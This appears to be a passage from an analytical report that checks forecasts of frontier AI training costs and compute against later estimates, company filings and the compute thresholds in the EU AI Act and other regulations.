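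Meta's training log for OPT-175B implies a cost of $1.98 million (793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour). The cloud method gave $1.5 million and the amortized method $0.7 million. For BLOOM, a €3 million grant covered the whole project, and the final run used 37% of the project's energy, which suggests a cost of about $1.2 million. The cloud method gave $2 million and the amortized method $0.8 million. Three of the four estimates are within a factor of 1.7 of the costs derived from the log and the grant. But the runs of interest here cost hundreds of times as much as these two.

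The trend's starting point is uncertain too. Cottier and colleagues think their amortized estimates for models trained on GPUs are generally accurate to within a factor of three or four, so GPT-4's true amortized cost could be from about $12 million to $160 million. Meyer (2024), in *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*, reported that Altman had put GPT-4's training cost at "more than" $100 million. If Altman meant the final run alone, the trend starts too low, but he may have been including experiments. Cottier and colleagues put the hardware cost of GPT-4's whole development at $90 million, excluding staff costs.

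The growth rate depends partly on the cost assigned to Google's TPUs. Google doesn't sell them, so Cottier and colleagues estimated that each chip cost the company about $5,000. Excluding the models trained on TPUs raises growth to 3.0 times a year, and the forecast for the start of 2027 from $1.1 billion to $2.6 billion.

### GPT-4.5 and Grok 4

GPT-4.5 came out almost two years after GPT-4. By then the amortized trend had reached about $220 million. The cloud trend, which starts at about $80 million for GPT-4 (twice the amortized cost) and grows 2.5-fold a year, had reached about $480 million.

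The hardware estimate of GPT-4.5's cost, about $390 million, is a cloud cost. An amortized cost for the same run requires a purchase price for the chips. If each H100 cost $50,000 including its share of the servers and network, and had lost value for 1.4 years before the run began, it was worth about $32,000 at the start. The run took 1.85 × 10^8 chip-hours, or about 21,100 chip-years:

$32,000 × 21,100 × 0.32 ≈ $220 million

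Energy averaged 9% of the cost in the models that Cottier and colleagues studied, and adding energy at that share would bring the total to about $240 million. The result is proportional to the assumed chip price, so it would be about $190 million at $40,000 per chip.

The trend therefore predicted GPT-4.5's cost very well when both numbers use the same definition of cost. It was too low by a factor of 1.1 on the amortized basis and too high by a factor of 1.2 on the cloud basis. Comparing the amortized trend of $220 million with the cloud estimate of $390 million would wrongly suggest that costs had risen much faster than forecast. Comparing the cloud trend of $480 million with the amortized estimate of $240 million would suggest that the forecast was too high by a factor of two.

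The cloud figure is probably closer to what OpenAI paid. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI owned no significant amount of AI hardware in 2024 and relied on cloud companies. The amortized figure is closer to what the run cost Microsoft, which owned the data centres.

Grok 4 is harder to score because Epoch AI's figure of about $500 million falls between the amortized trend for July 2025, about $300 million, and the cloud trend, about $670 million. xAI trained on its own chips, so an amortized cost is the more natural choice. The hourly cost also suggests that the figure is amortized. At 35% utilization, the outside estimate of Grok 4's compute implies about 400 million H100-hours, or $1.25 an hour, which is below the usual rent but close to the $1.30 an hour that the amortized calculation implies for GPT-4.5. If $500 million is an amortized cost, the amortized trend was too low by a factor of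 1.6.

### Has anyone spent a billion dollars on one run?

The deadline for the billion-dollar forecast is the start of 2027, less than a month away. No company has announced a model that cost that much to train. The best candidate with any public evidence is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI trained on more than 100,000 chips in what it called its largest run.

The same assumptions give a rough cost. If rents for a given amount of computing power fell at the rate Cottier and colleagues assume for hardware value, an H100-equivalent that cost $2.12 an hour in mid-2024 would have cost about $1.11 in mid-2026. A Blackwell chip, counted as 2.5 H100s, would then rent for about $2.80 an hour. Renting 100,000 of them would cost about $600 million for a 90-day run and about $1.0 billion for a 150-day run. Amortized costs would be about half as much.

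| Model | Basis | Trend from GPT-4 | Outside estimate | Error factor of the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | Amortized | $220 million | $240 million | 1.1, too low |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | Cloud | $480 million | $390 million | 1.2, too high |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | Amortized | $300 million | $500 million | 1.6, too low |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | Cloud | $670 million | $500 million | 1.3, too high |
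| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Amortized | $830 million | $300–500 million | 1.7 to 2.8, too high |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Cloud | $1.9 billion | $0.6–1.0 billion | 1.9 to 3.2, too high |

The two Grok 4 rows are alternatives, since the $500 million can only be one kind of cost. The GPT-6 Astra rows are the least certain. Rents may not have fallen so smoothly, since Anthropic paid much more for extra capacity in the third quarter of 2026 than it did under its long-term contracts. If rents per unit of computing power had stayed at their 2024 level, a 150-day run would have cost $1.9 billion, exactly on the cloud trend.

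The forecast seems more likely than not to prove too high, perhaps by a factor of two, if GPT-6 Astra is the costliest run anyone has announced. A cloud rental cost of $1 billion for that run could be mistaken for confirmation of the original $1 billion forecast, but that forecast was for amortized cost. The matching forecast for cloud rental at the start of 2027 is about $2.6 billion.

### Amodei's forecasts

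According to Meyer, Amodei suggested in August 2023 that models costing over $1 billion would appear in 2024 and that "by 2025 we may have a $10 billion model". Amodei gave similar figures in an April 2024 interview.

The most expensive known training run from 2024 was GPT-4.5's. Amodei's figure was 2.6 times its rental cost of $390 million and 4.2 times its amortized cost. The 2025 forecast of $10 billion was further off, at 20 times the $500 million cost of Grok 4. Anthropic spent only about $6.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in all of 2025, so it could not have trained a $10 billion model that year even if it had done nothing else. The simple trend was much closer in both years.

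Amodei said "may", and as the head of a leading developer he presumably knew about plans that outsiders did not. Those plans may have changed when reasoning training offered a cheaper way to improve models. Anthropic's own models from this period cost far less than his figures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

Amodei's forecasts fare very differently if his figures are read as hardware prices. At $50,000 each, 63,200 H100s, the midpoint for GPT-4.5, would cost $3.2 billion, so a forecast of $1 billion for 2024 would have been too low. A $10 billion cluster would need 200,000 H100s, which was a realistic size for 2025. Cottier and colleagues took Amodei to mean amortized cost, since he was talking about spending on a single run. That seems the fairer reading, but his wording is loose enough that a defender of the forecast could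 choose the hardware reading instead.

### The $140 billion extrapolation

In April 2024, Fortune published an article by Meyer with a more dramatic projection from Epoch AI, in which the hardware cost of the most expensive model reached $140 billion by 2030, not counting researchers' salaries. The stated range was very wide, and Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, called the median line "a naive extrapolation based on historical data" and said that it was not an all-things-considered forecast.

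Compute was growing about fourfold a year and hardware was becoming about 1.3 times more efficient, so costs were roughly tripling each year. At that rate (4/1.3), GPT-4's $40 million cost grows to about $146 billion by mid-2030. At 2.4 times a year, it grows to $24 billion, about one-sixth as much, because the seemingly minor difference in annual growth compounds over seven years. Epoch AI researchers published both growth rates within two months of each other.

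The forecast of $140 billion by mid-2030 can't be checked yet, but estimated costs are already below the path to it. That path reaches $360 million in February 2025, 1.5 times the amortized estimate for GPT-4.5, and $2.0 billion in September 2026, four to seven times the rough estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Costs would now have to grow fourfold to fivefold a year to reach $140 billion by mid-2030. Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the earlier research on compute growth, warned in 2023 that with continued growth on such a trend, the hardware for one model could in theory cost more than US GDP by around the mid-2030s.

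### What Anthropic's prospectus shows

Outsiders have since gained much better data on spending from company accounts. Anthropic's amended prospectus added the third quarter of 2026, when compute and infrastructure expense was $9.863 billion. That was more than the $8.945 billion EconoTimes reported for the whole first half. Sacra puts the total for the first nine months at $18.808 billion, 4.3 times the figure for the same months of 2025.

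Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a series of short analyses, puts growth in total spending over a longer period at about fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Both rates are higher than the 2.4-fold annual trend in the cost of single runs.

The prospectus combines training and serving in its main compute figure and omits most of what an outsider would need to separate them. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) point out in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that the prospectus does not give the number of tokens Anthropic processed for customers, the cost per token, or how much of the contracted computing capacity is in use. They want the US Securities and Exchange Commission to require such figures, much as it already requires oil producers to report the average cost of a barrel.

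The compute and infrastructure expense can still be split roughly between serving and R&D, using the margin in the title of The Information's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. If 85% is the margin on serving customers, then serving cost 15% of revenue. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.286 billion, so serving would have cost about $2.4 billion, or 27% of the expense, leaving about $6.5 billion for R&D. This agrees with Downing's report that less than a third went to serving, although both may come from the same passage in the filing.

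The filing has not yet yielded a cost for any single model. Even the R&D total is hard to match to work done in the same months. Anthropic contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and Strauss and O'Reilly compare this to an airline's leases, in which payments begin when the aircraft arrive, whether or not the seats are filled. Idle chips therefore also count as compute expense. Prices also vary within a quarter, and about $5 billion of the third-quarter expense was for short-term capacity.

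Anthropic's accounting for compute is also changing. Until recently it mostly bought cloud services and recorded the expense as capacity became available, so its reported costs resembled cloud costs. It now leases more equipment directly, including $161 billion in five-year leases with Broadcom, which it records more like an investment. The costs in later filings will therefore be closer to amortized costs, and a growth rate calculated across the change will mix the two measures.

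Some of the largest numbers in the prospectus are commitments to future spending. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports commitments of $542 billion to $567 billion for compute and infrastructure. The contracts last for up to 20 years and cover serving models as well as research, so they don't confirm forecasts of enormous training runs.

### OpenAI's spending

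OpenAI has grown from a larger base. In 2024, it spent $5 billion on R&D compute and about $1.8 billion on inference, the computing needed to answer users' requests, according to Epoch AI. The inference figure probably excludes what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. That implies about $17 billion for 2025. OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which became public through the press, are consistent with this figure. capefearadvisors reports that they show costs of $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest compute supplier, though some of those payments may not have been for compute.

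A forecast that the cost of OpenAI's largest run would grow as fast as its compute budget would have been reasonable but too high. Tripling every year from GPT-4.5's $390 million gives $2.1 billion by September 2026, which is two to three and a half times the rough cloud estimate for GPT-6 Astra. The trend of 2.4-fold growth a year gives $1.5 billion from the same starting point, which is closer but still too high.

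### How much of the spending goes into final runs?

Denain and Wu estimated that the final training runs of released models accounted for 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai.

The OpenAI figure comes from Epoch AI's earlier work. Press reports put OpenAI's 2024 spending at $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it estimated that OpenAI spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024 and $5 billion in total. If the research cost was spread over three years instead, the total would be $6 billion and final training runs would make up 8% of it.

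Epoch AI's total for final runs covers the models that OpenAI released or announced from about the end of March 2024 to the end of March 2025. GPT-4.5 makes up about four-fifths of that total, so the accuracy of the final runs' share depends heavily on the hardware estimate of GPT-4.5's cost. The share would be about 4% if GPT-4.5 had cost $110 million, as the benchmark imputation implies, and about 17% if it had cost $750 million, the top of the likely range.

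Open models matter much more in the other two estimates. MiniMax and Z.ai listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and disclosed in their listing documents that they had spent $141 million and $216 million, respectively, on R&D compute over 12-month periods. Both companies publish most of their models, so Denain and Wu could take the training compute for many of these models from Epoch AI's database and convert it to dollars. In each simulated draw, they used the same utilization and rental price for all models, since a company that pays high rents for one run probably pays them for the others.

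MiniMax's share is uncertain because its largest item is Hailuo 02, a video model whose training cost Denain and Wu estimate at between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%, but this is a lower bound because the total still includes R&D spending on those models. Z.ai's share may be too high because the disclosed spending covers computing services from outside suppliers but leaves out hardware that Z.ai itself used for R&D.

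These are also shares of spending. Final runs' shares of FLOP are probably higher, because experiments lose more chip time to failed jobs, debugging and waiting. If OpenAI's final runs achieved 35% utilization and everything else 15%, final runs would account for 20% of the FLOP but 9.6% of the spending.

If Anthropic's spending on final runs was within the three companies' range as a share of R&D compute, its final runs in the first half of 2026 would have cost $0.6 billion to $1.5 billion in total, out of an estimated $6.5 billion of R&D compute. A single billion-dollar run would have been possible only near the top of that range, and would have left little for Anthropic's other models. However, none of the three companies was as large as Anthropic is now, so its share could easily be outside theirs.

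### Forecasting development costs from open models

Developing an open model costs more than its final training run, because developers also use compute for experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning. To account for this, Cottier and colleagues multiplied the compute in the final run by a factor they put between 1.2 and 4, with a median of 2.2.

Most of the evidence for that factor came from openly documented projects. Smaller versions of BLOOM took about 63% of the compute used to train the BLOOM models. Meta's OPT team put the total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run, and an estimate for Meta's wider AI infrastructure had experimentation using half as many resources as training. The closed example was GPT-3, for which OpenAI used at least 14% as much compute on smaller versions as on the main model.

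In the later spending data, R&D compute cost 10.4 times as much as final runs at OpenAI, 8.1 times as much at Z.ai and 4.4 times as much at MiniMax, all above the earlier range of factors. For GPT-4.5, the median factor of 2.2 would have put compute for the whole development at about $860 million. OpenAI spent nearly six times that on R&D compute in 2024.

The comparison is not quite fair to Cottier and colleagues. They estimated the compute behind a single model, while the later figures include basic research and work on models that OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai never released. But some of the difference is probably real. BLOOM and OPT-175B date from 2022, before developers spent heavily on synthetic data and reasoning training. OpenAI had also already shown with GPT-3 that such models were possible, so the developers of BLOOM and OPT-175B had less to find out.

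Companies behind the frontier should need fewer experiments, because they can learn from published papers, rumours and the leading models' output. MiniMax fits this pattern. Anthropic says MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude, which could have replaced some of its own research. Z.ai doesn't fit, since its share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and the error bars are wide.

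An analyst can still use an open model's run cost to estimate the cost of copying a known result, but it is a poor guide to what the developer spent. If the final run's share of R&D compute spending matched those found at the three companies, a run like DeepSeek-V3's, at $5.6 million, would correspond to R&D compute of $25 million to $58 million. Staff would add more. In the four projects that Cottier and colleagues examined in detail, researchers' pay, including equity, made up 29 to 49% of total development cost.

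## What have notifications to regulators revealed?

Several governments have written rules that depend directly on training compute. A developer that must notify a regulator when its model exceeds a FLOP threshold has to calculate the model's training compute first, so these notifications could in principle provide figures that outsiders can only estimate. So far, they have not produced a public compute figure for GPT-4.5, Claude 4 or Gemini 2, and no list of notified models seems to be public as of early December 2026.

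### The rules that depend on training compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that training compute is currently the best metric for identifying models that deserve oversight, because it correlates with a model's capabilities and risks and developers can quantify it. The paper treats a threshold as a first filter, after which regulators should look at the model itself.

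| Rule | Line (FLOP) | Status in December 2026 | Main duties above the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Notify the European Commission, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents |
| US executive order of October 2023 | 10^26 | Revoked in January 2025 | Report on training and safety tests to the federal government |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a report on each new model; large developers also publish a safety framework |
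| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26, with further conditions | In force since January 2026 | Assess and reduce risks, report the results to the government |

The EU line is about half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. The other three are about five times that estimate.

The US order covered training as well as release. If the hardware estimate for GPT-4.5 is right, its training run passed 10^26 FLOP in 2024, while the order was in force. The government may therefore have received a report on the run that outsiders have tried hardest to estimate, but it has not published one. President Trump revoked the order a month before xAI released Grok 3, the first model in Epoch AI's data trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

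California's law counts the compute from later retraining together with that of the original run, according to Zhang Ying (2026) on the Chinese news site Huxiu. Its main disclosure duties begin when a developer deploys a model, and they don't include publishing a FLOP figure. Developers also publish safety reports voluntarily, so a report on a new model doesn't prove that the model passed 10^26 FLOP.

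### How developers count under the EU rules

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold, or of learning that it will. Because developers have to reserve chips in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total training compute before a large pre-training run starts. The Commission could therefore learn about a model months before the public does.

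Developers may choose how to calculate total training compute, and the Commission's guidelines offer one method based on the model's architecture and one based on hardware. Outsiders use much the same methods when they multiply parameters by tokens or count chip-hours, but a developer knows the real inputs. Steptoe, a law firm, puts the fine for giving the authorities incorrect or misleading information at up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover. A notified figure should therefore be more reliable than a remark in an interview.

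The EU total can be larger than the compute of the final training run. If a developer generates training data with another model and doesn't make that data public, the compute used to generate it counts too, although the compute that trained the other model does not. DeepSeek-V3's run took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU line. A run of that size would cross the line if a teacher model with 400 billion active parameters had written more than about 8 trillion tokens for it:

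3.3 × 10^24 + 2 × 4 × 10^11 × 8.4 × 10^12 ≈ 10^25 FLOP

The European Commission also treats everything a developer builds on one large pre-training run as a single model, whatever the releases are called. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, so they may well be one model under this rule. The Commission acknowledges that determining whether a release is a new model may require unpublished technical details.

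### What the public can see

The AI Act requires the European Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets and confidential business information (European Commission, *Article 52*). The Commission's published answers to common questions describe the notification duty at length but name no notified model and mention no list. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announces a list of more than 180 organisations that signed a code on labelling AI-generated content, rather than a list of models.

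A published list might still contain no FLOP figures. Google withheld Gemini 2.5's compute on the grounds that competitors could use the information, and it could make the same argument to the Commission.

Enforcement has revealed little more. On 24 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, sent developers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. The AI Office must therefore have a working idea of which developers those are. According to Zhang, the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 30 other suppliers, but the Commission did not publish the full list.

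The timing of the law is a bigger problem for checking the older estimates. Models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 don't have to comply until 2 August 2027. GPT-4.5, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all came out before the 2025 date, so a complete and accurate list in 2026 could omit all four.

The European Commission notes that the grace period can also cover a model released now, if the developer built it on an older pre-training run. GPT-5 came out five days after the cut-off and probably involved no large new pre-training run, so OpenAI may not have needed to notify the Commission of it as a new model. The lack of a notification would therefore not show that training GPT-5 took less than 10^25 FLOP.

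Another gap concerns unreleased models, because the Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Zhang argues that this leaves it unclear whether the duties apply to a powerful model that a company is still testing, and contrasts the Act with an Illinois law that names development as a trigger. The Commission narrows the gap by counting some internal use as placing a model on the market, for example when the model is essential to a service sold in the EU. But a model that a laboratory uses only for its own experiments could stay off the list however much compute it took.

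The list would not exactly match the set of models above 10^25 FLOP. A developer can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and if the Commission agrees, the model loses the label even though its compute hasn't changed. The Commission can also designate a model below the line, but it seems in no hurry to develop that power. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reports that an internal document listed the criteria for designation among the rules the Commission had given lower priority for the year.

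### What a notification could settle

A notification shows which side of a compute threshold a model is on, so it helps decide between competing estimates only if the threshold lies between them. Both estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute, 6.4 × 10^25 and 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP, are above the EU threshold, so an EU notification could not show which is more accurate.

A notification threshold of 10^26 FLOP could distinguish between the two estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute. If OpenAI confirmed that the model was above the threshold, the estimate from test scores would be too low by a factor of at least 1.6. If the model was below it, the midpoint of the hardware estimate would be too high by a factor of at least 2.3. The threshold also falls within Epoch AI's range for Claude Opus 4.

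Epoch AI's only claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro is that it took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. An EU notice would confirm this, but Google's hardware disclosures already make it very likely.

Two thresholds together narrow the estimate more than one does. A model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP must be within a factor of 3.2 of the geometric midpoint, 3.2 × 10^25. A typical benchmark imputation is more accurate, off by a factor of 2.2, but it can miss by much more, while the factor of 3.2 is a certain limit.

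Anthropic has voluntarily given an upper limit of 10^26 FLOP for the training compute of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and most of its 2026 models. It may have chosen that number for its legal significance, though it is also a convenient round one. The public has learned more about closed models from these informal remarks than from any notification. An EU notification would also show which of the 2026 models exceeded 10^25 FLOP.

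### How many models are above the EU line?

Without an official list, the best public substitute is Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, which had 33 entries in mid-2025. Epoch AI reviewed releases from companies known to have enough hardware, then searched benchmark leaderboards and the most-downloaded large open models for others. The groups below are based on the reason Epoch AI gave for including each model.

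| Basis for inclusion | Models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters and training data, or a FLOP figure from the developer | 8 | Llama 3.1 405B, Inflection-2 |
| Hardware, cost or another company statement | 6 | GPT-4, Grok-3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Benchmark imputation | 7 | GPT-4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Imputation combined with other evidence | 2 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Mistral Large 2 |
| Comparison with an imputed model | 2 | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 |
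| Performance and the developer's resources, without a FLOP figure | 8 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Veo 3 |

A third of the entries therefore depend at least partly on imputation, and through it on open models. Some of the last group do too, since Epoch AI reasoned that o1 was probably built on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o, whose own figure is imputed. Epoch AI had no standard benchmarks for video models such as Google's Veo 3, so it compared their quality with that of Meta's Movie Gen, which took slightly less than 10^25 FLOP to train.

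The count of 33 is fairly sensitive to imputation errors. If the seven purely imputed figures were all too high by the average factor of 2.2, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro would fall below the 10^25 line and GPT-4 Turbo would be right on it. If they were all too high by a factor of 5, only GPT-4.5 among the seven would stay above the line, and the count would drop to 27. Epoch AI also names 22 more models that it thinks are below 10^25 but can't confidently rule out, and the count would be 55 if all of them were above it. Neither extreme is likely, but the true number could easily differ from 33 by several models.

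The Commission would probably count fewer models from the same evidence. Epoch AI lists GPT-4o, o1 and o3 separately. It does the same for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose pre-training loss is also about the same. If each group came from one pre-training run, the 33 entries become 30. One of the 30, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, was still in training.

### Forecasts of the number of models

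The most detailed forecast is Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025). It covers notable models, which include record-setting, highly cited and widely used ones, and counts only those that involve a new training run.

Epoch AI first projected the compute of the largest run in each year from the money invested in its cluster, the performance of chips per dollar and the length of the run. It then assumed that other models would be spread out below the largest run roughly as they had been from 2010 to 2024. In simplified form,

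models above a line in a year = new notable models × share with compute above (line / largest run)

If the largest run takes 10^27 FLOP, for instance, a model needs more than a tenth of that to exceed 10^26.

In the median scenario, the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year and the number of new notable models grows by 18% a year. In the conservative scenario, investment levels off once companies finish the clusters already under construction. The aggressive scenario includes a cluster costing about $1 trillion by 2030.

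| Notable models above 10^26 FLOP | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | – | 10 | – |
| Start of 2027 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| Start of 2028 | – | 80 | – |
| Start of 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The forecast for the start of 2027 is almost due, but nobody outside the laboratories can count the models above 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 is above that level. GPT-4.5 and GPT-6 Astra very probably are too, judging by their hardware, and Claude Opus 4 may be. Grok 4 would be a fifth if xAI did not build it on Grok 3's pre-training run. Google's recent models, Anthropic's largest ones and models from developers that disclose even less could add several more.

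The median scenario's count of 30 models above 10^26 FLOP still looks too high. If compute grew 4.6-fold a year from Grok 3, the largest run would reach about 8 × 10^27 FLOP by the start of 2027. The rough estimate for GPT-6 Astra, 6.8 × 10^26, is less than a tenth of that. When the largest run is smaller, fewer models exceed a fixed threshold. In the median scenario, 11 models a year use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute by 2030, which implies about 7 in 2026. If the largest run of 2026 used around 10^27 FLOP, a tenth of that is 10^26, so about 7 new models would exceed 10^26 that year, instead of the 20 that the median implies. Anthropic's remark about its 2026 models also suggests a lower count. The final number is probably closer to the conservative 10 than to 30, and still within Epoch AI's scenarios.

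Another forecast from spring 2025 used the same Epoch AI dataset and also modelled how releases are distributed over training compute. Its 90% interval for the end of 2028 is 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26. Epoch AI's median projection for that date is roughly 140 to 160 models above 10^26, which is at or just above the top of the other forecast's interval. The two forecasts use much of the same evidence, so they differ mostly because of their assumptions.

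It is too early to score the interval for 10^25 FLOP, but Epoch AI's count indicates the pace needed to reach it. Developers produced the 33 models in a little over two years, or about 14 a year. Reaching 103 by the end of 2028 would take about 20 a year from mid-2025, and reaching 306 would take nearly 80. The low end looks easy to reach, since 10^25 FLOP is now a small training run for a leading developer. The total may be hard to verify, because Epoch AI's list has no entries after mid-2025 and an official list would leave out older models until 2027.

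### Is the EU threshold out of date?

In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in April that the threshold reflected the technology of 2023 and that tens of models were likely to pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

The Act lets the Commission adjust the threshold without new legislation, and the Commission says it will do so when technological developments require it. Its Joint Research Centre worked with outside experts on the question from September 2024 to June 2025, and one of the six reports it announced in October 2025 is about compute thresholds (European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 2025). EU lawmakers amended the AI Act in 2026, but the Commission's July announcement mentions only new bans and a delay to the rules for high-risk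 systems, not a change to the threshold. Bertuzzi also notes that changing the threshold has a drawback, because developers want to know in advance which rules will apply to them.

The argument for raising the AI Act's threshold is that lawmakers meant it for the most advanced models. At 6.8 × 10^26 FLOP, GPT-6 Astra's run would be 68 times the threshold. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), citing Epoch AI, put the cost of a run at the threshold at tens of millions of euros. At the mid-2026 rental price assumed for GPT-6 Astra and 35% utilization, such a run would cost only about $9 million, which many more companies can afford. Epoch AI warns that a regulator would need either much more staff or a threshold that rises over time.

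Efficiency gains are an argument against raising the 10^25 FLOP threshold. If the compute needed for a given ability falls 1.9-fold a year, a developer could match GPT-4 with less than 10^25 FLOP after 14 months, or after only 5 months if the compute falls sixfold a year. DeepSeek-V3, probably a better model than GPT-4, is well below the threshold. A fixed threshold therefore covers a growing number of models but also misses increasingly capable ones, and raising or lowering it fixes only one of these problems.

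Regulators could instead define the threshold relative to the largest run so far. Under the spring 2025 forecast, a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest run would capture 14 to 16 new models each year through 2028. But regulators would need to know the size of the largest run, which for a closed model depends on the developer reporting an actual FLOP figure. A model could also drop out of scope when a competitor trained a larger one, even though the first model was no less dangerous than before.

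Simply raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP would align it with those of California and South Korea, and would make each notification more informative about models like GPT-4.5. It would also mean that most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, were no longer automatically presumed to pose systemic risk.
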